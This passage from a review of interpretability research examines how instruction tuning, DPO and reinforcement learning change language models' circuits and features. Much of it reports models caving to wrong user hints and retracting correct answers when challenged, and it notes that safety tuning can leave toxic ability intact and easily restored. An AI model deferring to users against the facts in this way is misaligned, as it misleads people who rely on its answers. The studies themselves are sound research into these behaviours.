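*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". It replaced the shuffled examples with text of similar length and probability that gave no information about the task. In the best models, the resulting vectors raised accuracy on prompts without instructions from below 20% to above 50%.

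The heads behind these vectors mostly differed from the heads used for examples. The top 20 heads for instructions and the top 20 for examples had seven in common in Llama 3.2 3B and four in Llama 3.1 8B, or Jaccard overlaps of 0.21 and 0.11, respectively. Pandere and colleagues found overlaps of 0.60 to 0.82 between base models and their tuned versions. The methods and tasks differ, but switching from examples to instructions can apparently change the top heads more than post-training does.

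In OLMo 2 7B, vectors from examples worked well at every checkpoint. Vectors from instructions were weaker in the base model, improved after SFT and again after DPO, and hardly changed in the final reinforcement learning stage. Davidson and colleagues infer that post-training gives the model another way to work out the task, without changing how it does so from examples.

Davidson and colleagues also added instruction vectors from post-trained models to the corresponding base models. In three base models, this raised accuracy nearly to the level that the vectors produced in the post-trained models. The later layers of those base models could therefore already carry out the tasks but had lacked a good enough signal about which one to do. In the two Llama 3.2 base models, the vectors had almost no effect or did slight harm. The tasks all have short answers, and the researchers added every vector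 at the same relative depth. That depth seems to have been a poor choice for the Llama 3.1 8B base model and may explain part of its apparent weakness with instructions.

Older work also suggested that tuning makes processing depend more on instructions. *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (2023) measured how much attention changed when an instruction preceded a sentence. In the base model LLaMA, attention changed mostly in the early layers. In Alpaca and Vicuna, which were tuned from LLaMA, the change grew again in the deeper layers, but not when the prefix was meaningless. In *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2024) used gradients to estimate which prompt words influence a response. They concluded that tuning helps models recognise the instruction and keep using it throughout the response, and leads attention heads to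 capture more relationships involving instruction verbs. Measurements like these show that attention changed, but not whether the change affects the answer.

### A summary at the end of the instruction

When an instruction comes before the text it applies to, causal masking gives the model a choice. It can finish processing the instruction at once, or leave the work until it has read the rest. Bigoulaeva and colleagues tested this on the base, SFT and DPO checkpoints of OLMo 2, with pairs of tasks that share a query. Given "tiger", for example, one instruction asks for the animal's typical colour and another asks whether it can fly. The experiment has three steps:

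1. Run the model on the instruction and the query, and save the residual stream at the last token of the instruction, which is always a full stop or a colon.
2. Run it on the query alone, with a meaningless filler token where the instruction was.
3. Repeat step 2, but overwrite the filler token's vector at one layer, or at two layers at once, with the saved one.

The query comes later in the prompt, so the saved vector can't contain information about it. If patching in the vector raises the right answer's rank, the vector must contain information about the task. Bigoulaeva and colleagues call it an instruction vector. They measured the answer's reciprocal rank, which is 1 for the top token, 0.5 for the second and 0.1 for the tenth. The table gives the largest average rise for each task in the one-billion-parameter models, with the patched layers in brackets. Where several patches tied, it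 lists one with the fewest layers.

| Task | Base | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym of an adjective | 0.16 (1 and 14) | 0.14 (3) | 0.13 (3 and 14) |
| Comparative of an adjective | 0.08 (1) | 0.08 (0) | 0.07 (0) |
| Colour of an animal | 0.15 (6 and 13) | 0.11 (5 and 13) | 0.12 (5 and 13) |
| Whether an animal can fly | 0.17 (4 and 8) | 0.05 (3 and 7) | 0.04 (3 and 7) |

The base model clearly forms these summaries, and in this small model they had at least as much effect as those of the tuned versions. In the seven-billion-parameter models, the tuned versions' summaries had larger effects. The increases were modest, though. An increase of 0.17 is roughly equivalent to moving an answer from 50th place to fifth, so patching one or two layers usually restored only part of the instruction's effect.

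Some pairs of layers did much more together than separately. In the base model, patching layers 4 and 8 raised the score on the flying task by 0.17. Neither layer alone was among the ten best patches, so neither can have raised it by more than about 0.05. Bigoulaeva and colleagues call this superadditivity. Writing *f* for the effect of a patch,

$$f(\text{layers } i \text{ and } j)>f(\text{layer } i)+f(\text{layer } j)$$

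This is a graded version of the AND gate that Heimersheim and Nanda describe, and causes the same problem. A search that patches one component at a time would give layers 4 and 8 low scores and might leave both out of the circuit. Superadditivity is probably less widespread than Bigoulaeva and colleagues suggest. They report that it holds for all models and tasks, but their statistical test also passes pairs whose joint score only equals the sum of their separate scores. In the SFT model's antonym task, layer 3 scored 0.14 both alone and with the last layer, and that pair passed.

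They then studied how the model uses the summaries. Because patching single components could mislead, they traced paths through the one-billion-parameter models without changing anything. At each step they followed the token that a head attended to most, and they kept the paths that would, on their own, place the right answer among the top 100 tokens. Usually, more of these paths started at the instruction's last token than at any other token. The exception was the instruction "Given an animal, state whether or not it can fly ...", for which most paths started at the first full stop, where only the answer format is still missing.

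Paths for different instructions ran through nearly the same heads in the earliest layers and through different heads in later layers. Bigoulaeva and colleagues therefore describe instruction vectors as circuit selectors. They argue that base models build these vectors but need instruction tuning before the vectors can select a circuit.

The evidence that the models form a summary of the instruction is stronger than the evidence that only tuned models use it to select a circuit. A simple classifier could use the vectors to tell the tasks apart with over 98% accuracy, across 200 rewordings of each instruction, in both base and tuned models. The evidence about selection is weaker because the path tracing involves no intervention, and the paths concentrated at the end of the instruction in the base model too.

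The claim also needs to be reconciled with Davidson and colleagues' experiment, in which some base models could use a tuned model's task vector. They inserted that vector at the last position of the prompt, while Bigoulaeva and colleagues took theirs from the end of the instruction. If both studies are right, a base model can summarise an instruction and can also act on a clear signal at the end of the prompt, and tuning mainly improves the link between the two. This would fit Laubrock's finding that post-training changed how models processed the question after a passage more than how they processed the passage itself.

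### Hints that act through a few heads

A prompt can also change the answer without changing the task. Gupta and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong option. The hint was a user's opinion ("I think the answer is B"), a made-up earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about the wrong option, or an example showing the same question with the wrong answer. They say a model caves if it answers correctly without the hint but picks the hinted option with it. Depending on the model and the hint, tuned models caved on 4% to 98% of the questions they had answered correctly without it.

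Researchers usually treat these as separate biases. To test whether the biases share a mechanism, Gupta and colleagues replaced each head's output at the last prompt token with its output from the prompt without the hint, the same kind of patching that revealed the opinion heads in Llama. They ranked the heads by how many switched answers each patch reversed, then patched the top eight together, mostly on cases they hadn't used for the ranking.

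| Tuned model | Switched answers reversed by eight heads |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 44% |

In the first three models, random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8% of the switches. In the larger Qwen model, the effect is spread over more heads. Gupta and colleagues also chose heads using three kinds of hint and tested them on the fourth. These heads still reversed 81% to 98% of the switches in Llama and 60% to 75% in Gemma, so the eight heads aren't just separate mechanisms for each kind of hint.

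The paper divides the heads into readers and writers. From the last position, a reader most often attends to the letter of the hinted option. A writer reverses many switches when patched but attends mostly to other tokens. It is only partly established that readers find the hint and pass it to writers, as the names suggest. A head may attend to "B" because the model is already about to answer B, and the readers did this even on prompts without a hint. In Llama, most readers had little effect when patched alone.

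Gupta and colleagues tested the connection between the readers and the writers only in Gemma 2 2B. Patching three readers reversed 17 of 76 switches, but it reversed only one when the writers were held at their hinted values, so the readers act mostly through the writers. Patching three random heads from the same layers reversed ten switches, and holding the writers reduced that to three, so the writers also pass on effects from other heads.

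### Why base models seem immune

In chat format, the base model of Llama 3.1 8B never caved, while its tuned version caved on almost half of the questions. This is weak evidence that post-training created the behaviour, because a model can cave only on a question that it answers correctly without the hint, and the four base models that struggle with chat format answered just 11% to 16% of questions correctly without it. The result is different in plain text, as the table shows for questions that both versions of a model answered correctly.

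| Model | Chat format: base → tuned | Plain text: base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0% → 62% | 70% → 62% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2% → 37% | 71% → 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% → 48% | 75% → 58% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 19% → 77% | 33% → 43% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46% → 15% | 51% → 19% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 20% → 15% | 25% → 8% |

In plain text, tuning significantly reduced caving to hints in four models. Caving rose only in OLMo 2, and that increase isn't significant when measured from generated text instead of option-letter scores. Base models already tend to follow hints, but the chat template hides this tendency. The Llama base model caves 75% of the time in plain text and 0% with the template.

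This still leaves something for post-training to explain, because people use assistants in chat format. Tuning somehow makes both answering and caving happen there.

### Copying weights between models

Training may have changed the weights of the hint-following heads, but restoring the base model's weights had little effect on how often the model chose the hinted option. Gupta and colleagues copied the base model's query and output weights for three reader heads and three writer heads into the SFT checkpoint of Tülu 3 8B. They counted how often the model chose the hinted option on a fixed set of 400 questions, whether or not it knew the answer. The rate was 80% before the copy and 81% to 82% after. Copying the heads' key and value weights, or a whole attention layer, had no more effect. In Gemma 2 2B, copying base weights lowered the rate from 100% to between 95% and 99%.

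Copying early layers in the other direction, from the SFT checkpoint into the base model, did change behaviour. Copying only the MLPs of the first two layers raised the base model's rate from 21% to 57%. Copying the first 12 layers raised it to 90%, and raised accuracy without hints from 3% to 72%. The model's ability to answer in chat format and its tendency to give in to hints there therefore come largely from early layers, well before the hint-following heads.

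For the heads that the researchers identified, the result favours a trigger change, in which training alters the signals that reach an existing circuit. Those heads' own weights may still have changed in ways that matter elsewhere, and post-training could have added other heads to the circuit.

### Two hundred ordinary examples

If the heads need only the right signals, a little training should be enough to activate them. Gupta and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune the Llama 3.1 8B base model for 50 steps on 200 examples from Tülu 3's SFT data, none of which contained hints. In chat format, the resulting models chose the hinted option on 86% to 94% of the fixed set. The full SFT checkpoint, trained on about 939,000 examples, chose it on 80%. Even models fine-tuned on 200 examples about code chose it on 81% to 91%.

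The same heads were responsible for much of the new behaviour. Patching the eight heads found in Meta's Llama assistant reversed 54% to 73% of the switches in models trained on general examples, and 37% to 58% in those trained on code. Patching random sets of heads reversed at most 4%. But after the short training, the models trained on general examples answered only about half of the questions correctly without hints, compared with 73% for the full SFT checkpoint. When the experiment was repeated with Gemma 2 2B, the tuned model answered only 29% correctly.

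Some of the effect appeared without further training. Putting eight ordinary exchanges, written as chat turns, before the question raised the base model's rate from 22% to 69%. Gupta and colleagues compared these turns with the same text written as questions and answers without chat roles. On the 41 questions that the base model answered correctly with both versions, it switched to the hinted answer on 46% after the chat turns and on none after the plain version. In Gemma 2 2B the figures were 17% and 0%. The roles evidently matter, but the experiment can't show whether role markers would be enough on their own. When the chat turns were about a false claim instead, the base model mostly gave neither the correct nor the hinted answer.

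They also subtracted the base model's average activation at the last position from the SFT checkpoint's, using prompts without hints. Adding this one direction to the base model at layer 12 raised its rate from 18% to 87%, while a random direction had no effect. The direction can't contain any particular hint, because none of the prompts it came from had one. It seems to let the base model's existing machinery for hints operate. The shift measured on general prompts had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with this direction but raised the rate only to 28%, so the direction isn't simply an "assistant" direction.

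### What the reinforcement learning stage adds

Gupta and colleagues compared the Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 checkpoints from before and after the reinforcement learning stage. They used a finer measure than caving: how much a hint raises the probability of the hinted option, which they call susceptibility. Susceptibility rose in 12 of 13 comparisons, and 11 of the increases remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

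Across a set of mildly worded hints, susceptibility rose slightly in four models, by about 0.075 in Tülu 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, 0.015 in OLMo 2 13B and 0.031 in OLMo 2 32B. It was almost unchanged in Tülu 3 70B (−0.001), but reinforcement learning hardly altered that model's weights, so this result is weak evidence about large models in general. Susceptibility after post-training can also differ between models that share a base model. Meta's own assistant starts from the same base model as Tülu 3 8B, but its susceptibility was 0.15 to 0.16 lower.

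To find where the increase came from, Gupta and colleagues used the attention swap described earlier, exchanging the two checkpoints' attention patterns in the six layers just below the first reader. When the hint was a suggested answer, the swap moved 72% of the difference in susceptibility in one direction and 73% in the other for Tülu 3 8B, and 61% and 62% for OLMo 2 7B. Answers to questions without hints stayed correct.

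Swapping only the queries moved 54% to 57% of the difference in OLMo and 46% to 50% in Tülu. Neither swap shows whether reinforcement learning changed these layers themselves or something earlier. The layers already mattered before post-training, so the change looks more like gating than a new mechanism. When Gupta and colleagues increased the layers' attention to the hint in the Llama base model from none to four times its normal strength, susceptibility rose steadily from 0.05 to 0.23.

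### The criteria that failed

Gupta and colleagues wrote pass-or-fail rules before many of their experiments and recorded them in a log without outside timestamps. They list 13 rules that the results didn't meet, including several relevant to the attention swap.

One test required that swapping the six middle layers move more than twice as much of the difference as swapping any control set, which excluded the middle layers and the readers' layers. OLMo passed, but Tülu failed because two random sets moved 63% to 74%, as much as the middle layers did. Both sets included layer 17, which contains the main writer. Swapping that layer alone moved 64% to 68%, and swapping it together with the middle layers moved 88% to 89%. The researchers then drew 20 new random sets per model that excluded the middle layers, the readers and the writer, and none moved as much as 30%. This is good evidence that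 arbitrary disturbances don't cause the effect, but the researchers recognised layer 17's role only after the test failed, and on the same questions.

The readers also mattered less than expected. In a separate test, Gupta and colleagues scaled three readers' attention to the hint in one checkpoint to match the same readers in the other. They had required this change to move at least 60% of the difference, but it moved 36% to 37% in OLMo and none in Tülu, even though the readers' attention changed as intended. Most of what reinforcement learning added must therefore reach the answer by other routes, including other heads in the middle layers and, in Tülu, the writer's layer.

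They had also expected a single fixed shift of the queries in each middle layer to reproduce at least 30% of the difference. It reproduced about 50% in Tülu but only 23% to 24% in OLMo, so the change in OLMo apparently depends more on the prompt.

### Outside multiple choice

Choosing a letter may use heads that have little to do with agreeing with a user, so Gupta and colleagues tried open questions, where the user states a wrong answer in words. Patching the circuit's heads reversed 15.6% of the switched answers in Gemma 2 2B, compared with 1.3% to 7.1% for random sets. In Llama 3.1 8B, it reversed four of 56, only one more than the best random set. Patching only the writer heads in Llama reversed ten of the 56, which suggests that patching the reader heads as well partly counteracted this effect. Most of what makes these models give in on open questions must lie outside this circuit.

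The heads had more influence when the user challenged a correct answer. Patching them prevented 75% of the retractions in Gemma and 44% in Llama, where the target was 50%. In Llama, the whole effect came from the writers.

The model relies on attention to the user's hint whether the hint is right or wrong. Gupta and colleagues reduced attention to "I think the answer is X" to a tenth of its normal strength in every layer of Gemma 2 2B. This removed 75% of the caving caused by wrong hints and 76% of the accuracy gained from correct ones. Even when the user claimed to know nothing about the topic and to be almost certainly wrong, the model picked the user's option on 71% of questions, compared with 14% without the hint.

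All these measurements concern answers scored directly after the prompt. When Tülu 3 8B reasoned in writing first, caving to the hint fell from 84% to 10% on arithmetic, but only from 92% to 64% on knowledge questions. A model can recompute a sum as it writes, which presumably lets it correct the hint's effect, but it has no comparable way to check a fact it can only recall.

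## Changed connections, moved circuits and bypassed ones

Most of the studies that found the same heads before and after training used tasks the models could already do at least moderately well. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* that fine-tuning on such tasks mainly strengthens what is already there. They studied arithmetic instead, which small base models do badly.

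### Arithmetic that the model starts out bad at

Wang and colleagues used three open base models with 1.4 to 6.7 billion parameters. The table gives the accuracy of the smallest, Pythia-1.4B, before and after LoRA training on each task.

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction up to 100 | 46.9% | 97.4% |
| Addition and subtraction up to 500 | 9.9% | 69.7% |
| Multiplication and division | 39.8% | 96.3% |
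| Continuing a number sequence | 15.7% | 92.7% |
| Least common multiple | 18.8% | 92.8% |
| Evaluating a linear function | 32.0% | 98.6% |

They searched for a circuit before training and at ten checkpoints during it, using EAP-IG and keeping the top 5% of edges. Then they measured how much the circuit changed from one checkpoint to the next:

$$\text{change rate}=\frac{c_1+c_2+\dots+c_n}{n\,N}$$

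Here *N* is the number of nodes (or edges) in the original circuit, *n* is the number of steps between checkpoints, and each *c* is how many nodes (or edges) enter or leave the circuit in one step. If a circuit has 100 nodes and 2,000 edges, and 4 nodes and 200 edges change at a typical step, the rates are 4% for nodes and 10% for edges.

In the three tasks examined most closely, the change rate for edges was two to three times that for nodes. Edges also changed more than nodes under full fine-tuning and in the two larger models. Most of the changed edges were in the middle layers, while the early layers hardly changed.

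A larger change in edges than in nodes is weaker evidence of rewiring than it seems, because almost any disturbance would produce it. A head stays in the circuit as long as one of its edges does, so most of its edges can change without removing it.

Two other results suggest that the changes are real. The number of changed edges fell as accuracy levelled off, which wouldn't happen if the search returned a partly random circuit each time. Wang and colleagues also retrained the model with larger LoRA corrections in the five layers whose edges had changed most. Accuracy on sums up to 300 was 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when they enlarged the corrections in five random layers. This shows that those layers matter for learning the task, but not that any particular edge does.

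Such changes would be hard to see on tasks that a model has already mastered, because training on those tasks changes the model little. When a model trains on a one-token answer, the gradient on that token's logit has size 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already assigns to the token. The gradient's size is 0.02 when *p* is 0.98 and 41 times as large, 0.82, when *p* is 0.18.

But starting with a failing model makes the comparison harder to interpret. Even before training, the circuits reproduced the full model's behaviour fairly well, with a faithfulness of 77.5% for addition and subtraction and more than 80% for most other tasks, but that behaviour consisted largely of wrong answers. The comparison is therefore partly between a circuit for guessing and a circuit for calculating, and it would be surprising if they had the same connections.

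### Following a circuit through training

In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen and colleagues tracked circuits during supervised fine-tuning of Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B. They trained every weight on one target task, usually together with a second task the model was supposed to retain. They treated each weight matrix in an attention head or MLP as a separate component, so their circuits are more fine-grained than most.

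Their two measures, circuit distance (CD) and circuit stability (CS), use the effect *I* of each edge, which is how much the output logits change when the researchers patch it:

$$\text{CD}=\sum_{i\to j}\left|I_{\theta}(i\to j)-I_{\theta'}(i\to j)\right|,\qquad \text{CS}=\text{average of }\rho\,(C_s,C_{s'})$$

Here θ stands for the starting weights and θ′ for later ones, *s* and *s′* are random subsets, each containing a fifth of the data, and ρ is the rank correlation. Chen and colleagues rescale the distance to make tasks comparable.

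One experiment tested whether circuits change even when a model has nothing left to learn, using 500 questions per task that Mistral-7B already answered correctly. The table compares these tasks with three on which the model's initial accuracy was below 40%. Distances are in units of 0.00001.

| Task | Accuracy at start | Distance: attention | Distance: MLPs | Stability: attention | Stability: MLPs |
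|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | below 40% | 1.67 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| True-or-false logic | below 40% | 1.35 | 1.11 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Agreement ("girls ... themselves") | below 40% | 1.89 | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 100% | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Sentiment of a sentence | 100% | 1.05 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Finding what a blank refers to | 100% | 1.06 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

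Attention components shifted more than MLP components in five of the six rows, by a factor of 2.5 in arithmetic. For the choice of pronoun, the MLPs shifted slightly more. Mastery reduces the change but doesn't prevent it. The average attention distance was 0.97 on the mastered questions, compared with 1.64 on the tasks the model did badly. Training also lowered accuracy on the mastered questions by about 3 to 7 points, so some of the change there may be damage.

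Chen and colleagues interpret a large distance as a sign that a circuit has moved to other components, but the formula also counts changes in strength. Suppose three edges have effects of 4, 2 and 0. If training doubles them to 8, 4 and 0, the distance is 6, although the circuit uses the same edges as before. If the third edge instead takes over from the second, the effects become 4, 0 and 2, and the distance is only 4. A change in strength alone can therefore produce a larger distance than a move to other components.

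Two other things could inflate the figures for attention. Each layer has many more attention matrices than MLP matrices, so a sum over edges includes more attention terms. Attention effects are also less stable across data samples, especially in arithmetic, so more of the distance measured for them could be noise.

Training only the components of the old circuit is a better test of whether the circuit has moved. Chen and colleagues trained the 800 components that had mattered most before training and froze the rest. On arithmetic, this worked no better than training 800 random components. Choosing the components from the circuit found after ordinary training worked better.

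Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026, *Beyond Static Interpretability*) ran a similar test on individual weights in Mistral-7B, training a fifth of them and freezing the rest.

| Weights trained | Arithmetic | True-or-false logic |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 44% | 88% |
| Most important before training | 56% | 87% |
| Most important after a brief trial run | 87% | 93% |

The trial run used 1% of the training data and a very low learning rate, yet it was a much better guide to which weights to train for arithmetic than the untouched model. Measuring importance before training therefore misses many of the weights that training needs. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that learning arithmetic only strengthens the existing circuit. It doesn't prove that the final circuit uses different components, though, because a weight can be useful to train without being important afterwards.

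### Toxic vectors that stay in the model

Training can also leave a mechanism intact and keep the model from using it. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, found evidence of this in GPT-2 medium, a 24-layer base model that they trained with DPO to write less toxic text. They treat each MLP as a sum over its neurons:

$$\text{MLP}(x)=\sum_i \sigma(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

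Here σ is the MLP's nonlinear function. The key *k_i* determines which inputs activate neuron *i*, and the neuron then adds the value vector *v_i* to the residual stream. Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe to recognise toxic comments and selected the 128 value vectors closest to the probe's direction. Many of these vectors raise the scores of swear words or insults.

The DPO training data consisted of 24,576 pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences, with one ordinary and one toxic continuation in each pair. After training, the model's average toxicity score on 1,199 prompts known to elicit toxic text fell from 0.453 to 0.208. But the weights barely changed. Every parameter, including the toxic keys and value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original.

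The vectors that reached the toxic neurons were different. Tiny changes to many value vectors in earlier layers added up to a consistent shift in the residual stream, away from the directions that activate the toxic keys. Suppose the dot product of the stream and a toxic key is 3, so the neuron adds about three times its value vector. If earlier layers shift the stream so that the dot product is −1, the neuron is bypassed, meaning that it adds almost nothing although its own weights are the same.

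Lee and colleagues then multiplied seven toxic keys by ten. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, about where it had started, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as before. This shows that the toxic vectors still work, but enlarging the keys doesn't undo the bypass. In the formula above, a larger key changes how strongly inputs activate a neuron, but not which inputs activate it. The same change might have made the original model more toxic too.

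They also measured the drop in activation while each model wrote 20 tokens of its own. A model that writes milder text will activate toxic neurons less, whatever made the text milder. But some of the evidence concerns the prompt alone. On 295 prompts that the original model continued with a particular swear word, the trained model's layers favoured that word far less as the next word.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested how much of the drop in toxicity is explained by the toxic neurons' lower activations. They repeated the DPO training on GPT-2 medium and three larger models. Then, in each original model, they set the 256 most toxic neurons to the average activations those neurons had after DPO.

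| Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | Share of the fall due to toxic neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 24% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 2% |

The rest of the effect was spread over the whole network. After DPO, slightly more than half of all MLP neurons moved the stream away from the toxic direction, and the others moved it towards it. Patching all the neurons in the larger group reproduced most or all of DPO's effect, as expected, since they were chosen for moving the stream away from the toxic direction.

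Yang and colleagues reject the claim that DPO works mainly by reducing the activation of a few toxic neurons. But they confirm that value vectors hardly change and agree that training only masks the ability to write toxic text. Both studies used narrow training on base models, so neither shows how a finished assistant avoids toxic language.

### An ability behind a wrapper

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) found a more localised way to hide an ability. They used small models and artificial tasks, so they knew what each model had learned in pretraining.

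Jain and colleagues trained a model to count a chosen letter in a string. The letter was "a" in 99.9% of the examples. They then fine-tuned the model to count "b" on strings that always had one more "b" than "a", so it could get the right answer by counting each "a", as before, and adding one. They call such an added step a wrapper.

After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, the model seemed to have lost the ability to count how many times "a" occurred. Removing 5 to 15 neurons restored this ability and made the model worse at the new task. A linear probe could also still recover the count from the model's internal vectors. The researchers chose neurons whose removal would help the old task, but the small number needed is still informative.

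They also retrained models on the old task. When pretraining had included plenty of practice with both letters, the old ability returned within 100 to 1,000 steps. In the wrapper case it took about 3,000 steps, only somewhat fewer than the 4,500 needed by a model that had originally learned to count the other letter.

In a test with more natural language, Jain and colleagues took small models that write children's stories, fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists, and then trained them to write twists again. The table compares one of these models with a control whose pretraining data contained no twists.

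| Retraining steps | Twists after "removal" | Twists in the control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

The faster start suggests that fine-tuning had left much of the ability in the model, though not necessarily the whole original circuit, because even part of it could speed up relearning. Some of the other fine-tuning methods hardly removed twists, and one model still wrote them in 69% of its stories.

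Jain and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying abilities. The arithmetic results and one of their own experiments limit that claim. They built a model by hand to count "a", which made its attention patterns easy to read. After they fine-tuned it to count "b", it usually still attended to "a". Its attention changed only when the learning rate was higher and the model couldn't use the count of "a" to get the count of "b". Fine-tuning may therefore produce a wrapper when an old ability already gives nearly the right answer.

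The wrapper was also concentrated in a few neurons, while DPO spread its changes across the network. Lee and colleagues suggest that this difference arises because DPO, unlike ordinary fine-tuning, penalises a model for drifting from its starting point. Yang and colleagues found a wider spread, but their result can't test this explanation because they also used DPO.

### Why other studies find the same heads

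These results seem to conflict with the studies of false statements and object tracking, where the important heads mostly stayed the same. The studies differ in how the researchers trained the models, what they measured, and how well the models could do the task beforehand.

Wang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues trained on narrow tasks with short answers, while instruction tuning covers thousands of kinds of request. Narrow training might alter a circuit more because every example changes the same behaviour. But it doesn't always replace the important heads. Gupta and Gupta fine-tuned models on answering from a prompt, and the ones they examined still shared at least seven of their top eight heads with the starting model.

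When Chen and colleagues added ten other tasks to the training, the attention distance for the target task rose from 1.43 to 1.85, the opposite of what this explanation predicts. Ten short tasks are still far from a full instruction-tuning dataset, so breadth could matter in ways this experiment can't show. Wang and colleagues saw edges change more than nodes whether they trained every weight or only a LoRA correction, so that difference isn't the explanation either.

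Much of the conflict comes from what the researchers measured. Even within one pair of models, the answer depends on whether they compare heads or edges. Pandere and colleagues found that the importance of heads before and after instruction tuning had a rank correlation of 0.82 to 0.91, compared with 0.69 to 0.72 for edges.

A changed list of top edges can also exaggerate the change in wiring. Across the three model pairs of Pandere and colleagues, 199 edges were in the top 50 of at least one model in a pair, and 186 of them had effects with the same sign in both models. So an edge that drops off the list has usually become less important rather than reversed its effect. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) studies how a number in the prompt biases a model's estimate. Base and instruction-tuned models shared many of their top 5% of edges, only slightly fewer than the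 circuits for low and high numbers shared within one model.

The size of a circuit can change too. In *Circuit Condensation* (2026), ordinary LoRA fine-tuning roughly halved the size of the circuits that the search returned. This reduction alone could lower the overlap with the original to 0.5.

High overlap doesn't prove that the mechanism is the same. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports an average overlap of 0.56 between the components of EAP-IG circuits for different tasks. The circuits that two search methods found for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23. In the arithmetic study, the circuit for addition and subtraction shared 51 of its top 100 edges with the circuit for multiplication and division, an overlap of 0.34. Pandere and colleagues found an overlap of 0.39 between the circuits of the Qwen base model and its tuned version. These studies use different models and cut-offs,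 but an edge overlap near 0.4 can't establish that two circuits do the same thing. Lists of heads also leave out the MLPs, where most of the evidence for the toxicity bypass comes from.

Circuit distance, by contrast, includes every edge but doesn't separate changes in strength from changes in wiring. Gating could therefore produce a large distance in one study and high head overlap in another. Calculating both measures for the same models would show how often this happens.

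The remaining difference is whether the skill is new. The evidence for this is more direct, because Chen and colleagues used the same model, training method and measure for mastered and unmastered tasks, and found that the circuits for unmastered tasks changed more. Chen, Zhu and Wang also made arithmetic gradually harder, from two-digit to seven-digit numbers. As the problems got harder, the starting model became a less useful guide to which weights to train. But a new skill also needs stronger signals for the right answer, and these increase circuit distance even without rewiring.

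Whether a study finds that circuits changed clearly depends on what it measured. Circuits also change more when the skill is new, though some of that extra change may be in strength. The effect of narrow training is harder to isolate, because the studies that found the most change combined narrow training with tasks that the model did badly. To separate the two, researchers would have to train the same base model narrowly and, separately, broadly, and use the same measures in both cases to track one task the model had already mastered and one it hadn't.

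## Features that appear after chat training: refusal and the assistant role

Circuit comparisons start from a behaviour the researcher chose, such as adding numbers or repeating a false statement, so they can miss changes that nobody thought to test for. Comparing features avoids this problem in principle, because the researcher lists the concepts that a base model and its assistant version each represent, then looks for any that only the assistant has.

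It is harder to say when such a concept is new. Suppose an assistant has a feature that is active when a user says something false. The base model might have the same direction but activate it only on news articles that correct a rumour, in which case the difference is a trigger change. Or the base model might have separate features for false dates and false names, which post-training connected to a new, more general one. To call the feature new in the strictest sense, a researcher would have to show that no text activates such a direction in the base model, including text unlike a conversation.

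### One list of features for two models

Researchers at Anthropic introduced crosscoders in 2024 to make these comparisons. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, used one to compare the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The method has four steps:

1. Run both models on the same text, and save the residual stream vector at the same layer and position in each. The Gemma comparison used the middle layer.
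2. Combine the two vectors into a single list of feature strengths.
3. Rebuild each model's vector from that list, with a separate set of directions for each model.
4. Train the crosscoder in the same way as an ordinary sparse autoencoder, but on both models' vectors.

If *h* is a model's vector, with B for base and C for chat, the strength of feature *j* and the two rebuilt vectors are

$$f_j=\text{ReLU}\!\left(e_j^{B}\cdot h^{B}+e_j^{C}\cdot h^{C}+b_j\right),\qquad \hat h^{B}=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{B},\qquad \hat h^{C}=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{C}$$

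(leaving out a constant in each sum). ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The strength *f* is the same for both models, but the directions *d* can differ. If a feature is useless for rebuilding the base model's vectors, its base direction should shrink towards zero. The relative norm compares the lengths of the two directions:

$$\Delta_j=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\lVert d_j^{C}\rVert-\lVert d_j^{B}\rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d_j^{C}\rVert,\lVert d_j^{B}\rVert\right)}\right)$$

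The value is 0.5 when a feature's base and chat directions are equally long, and 0.95 when the chat direction has length 2 and the base direction has length 0.2. Minder and colleagues label a feature base-only if the value is below 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if it is above 0.9. A chat-only feature's base direction is therefore less than a fifth as long as its chat direction. With the original training method, the crosscoder had 53,569 shared features, 1,437 base-only features and 3,176 chat-only features.

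### Two ways to mistake an old concept for a new one

Most of those 3,176 features were not new. The original method keeps the number of active features low by adding a penalty to the training loss. For each active feature, the penalty is its strength multiplied by the total length of its two directions. Minder and colleagues show that this penalty can cause two errors.

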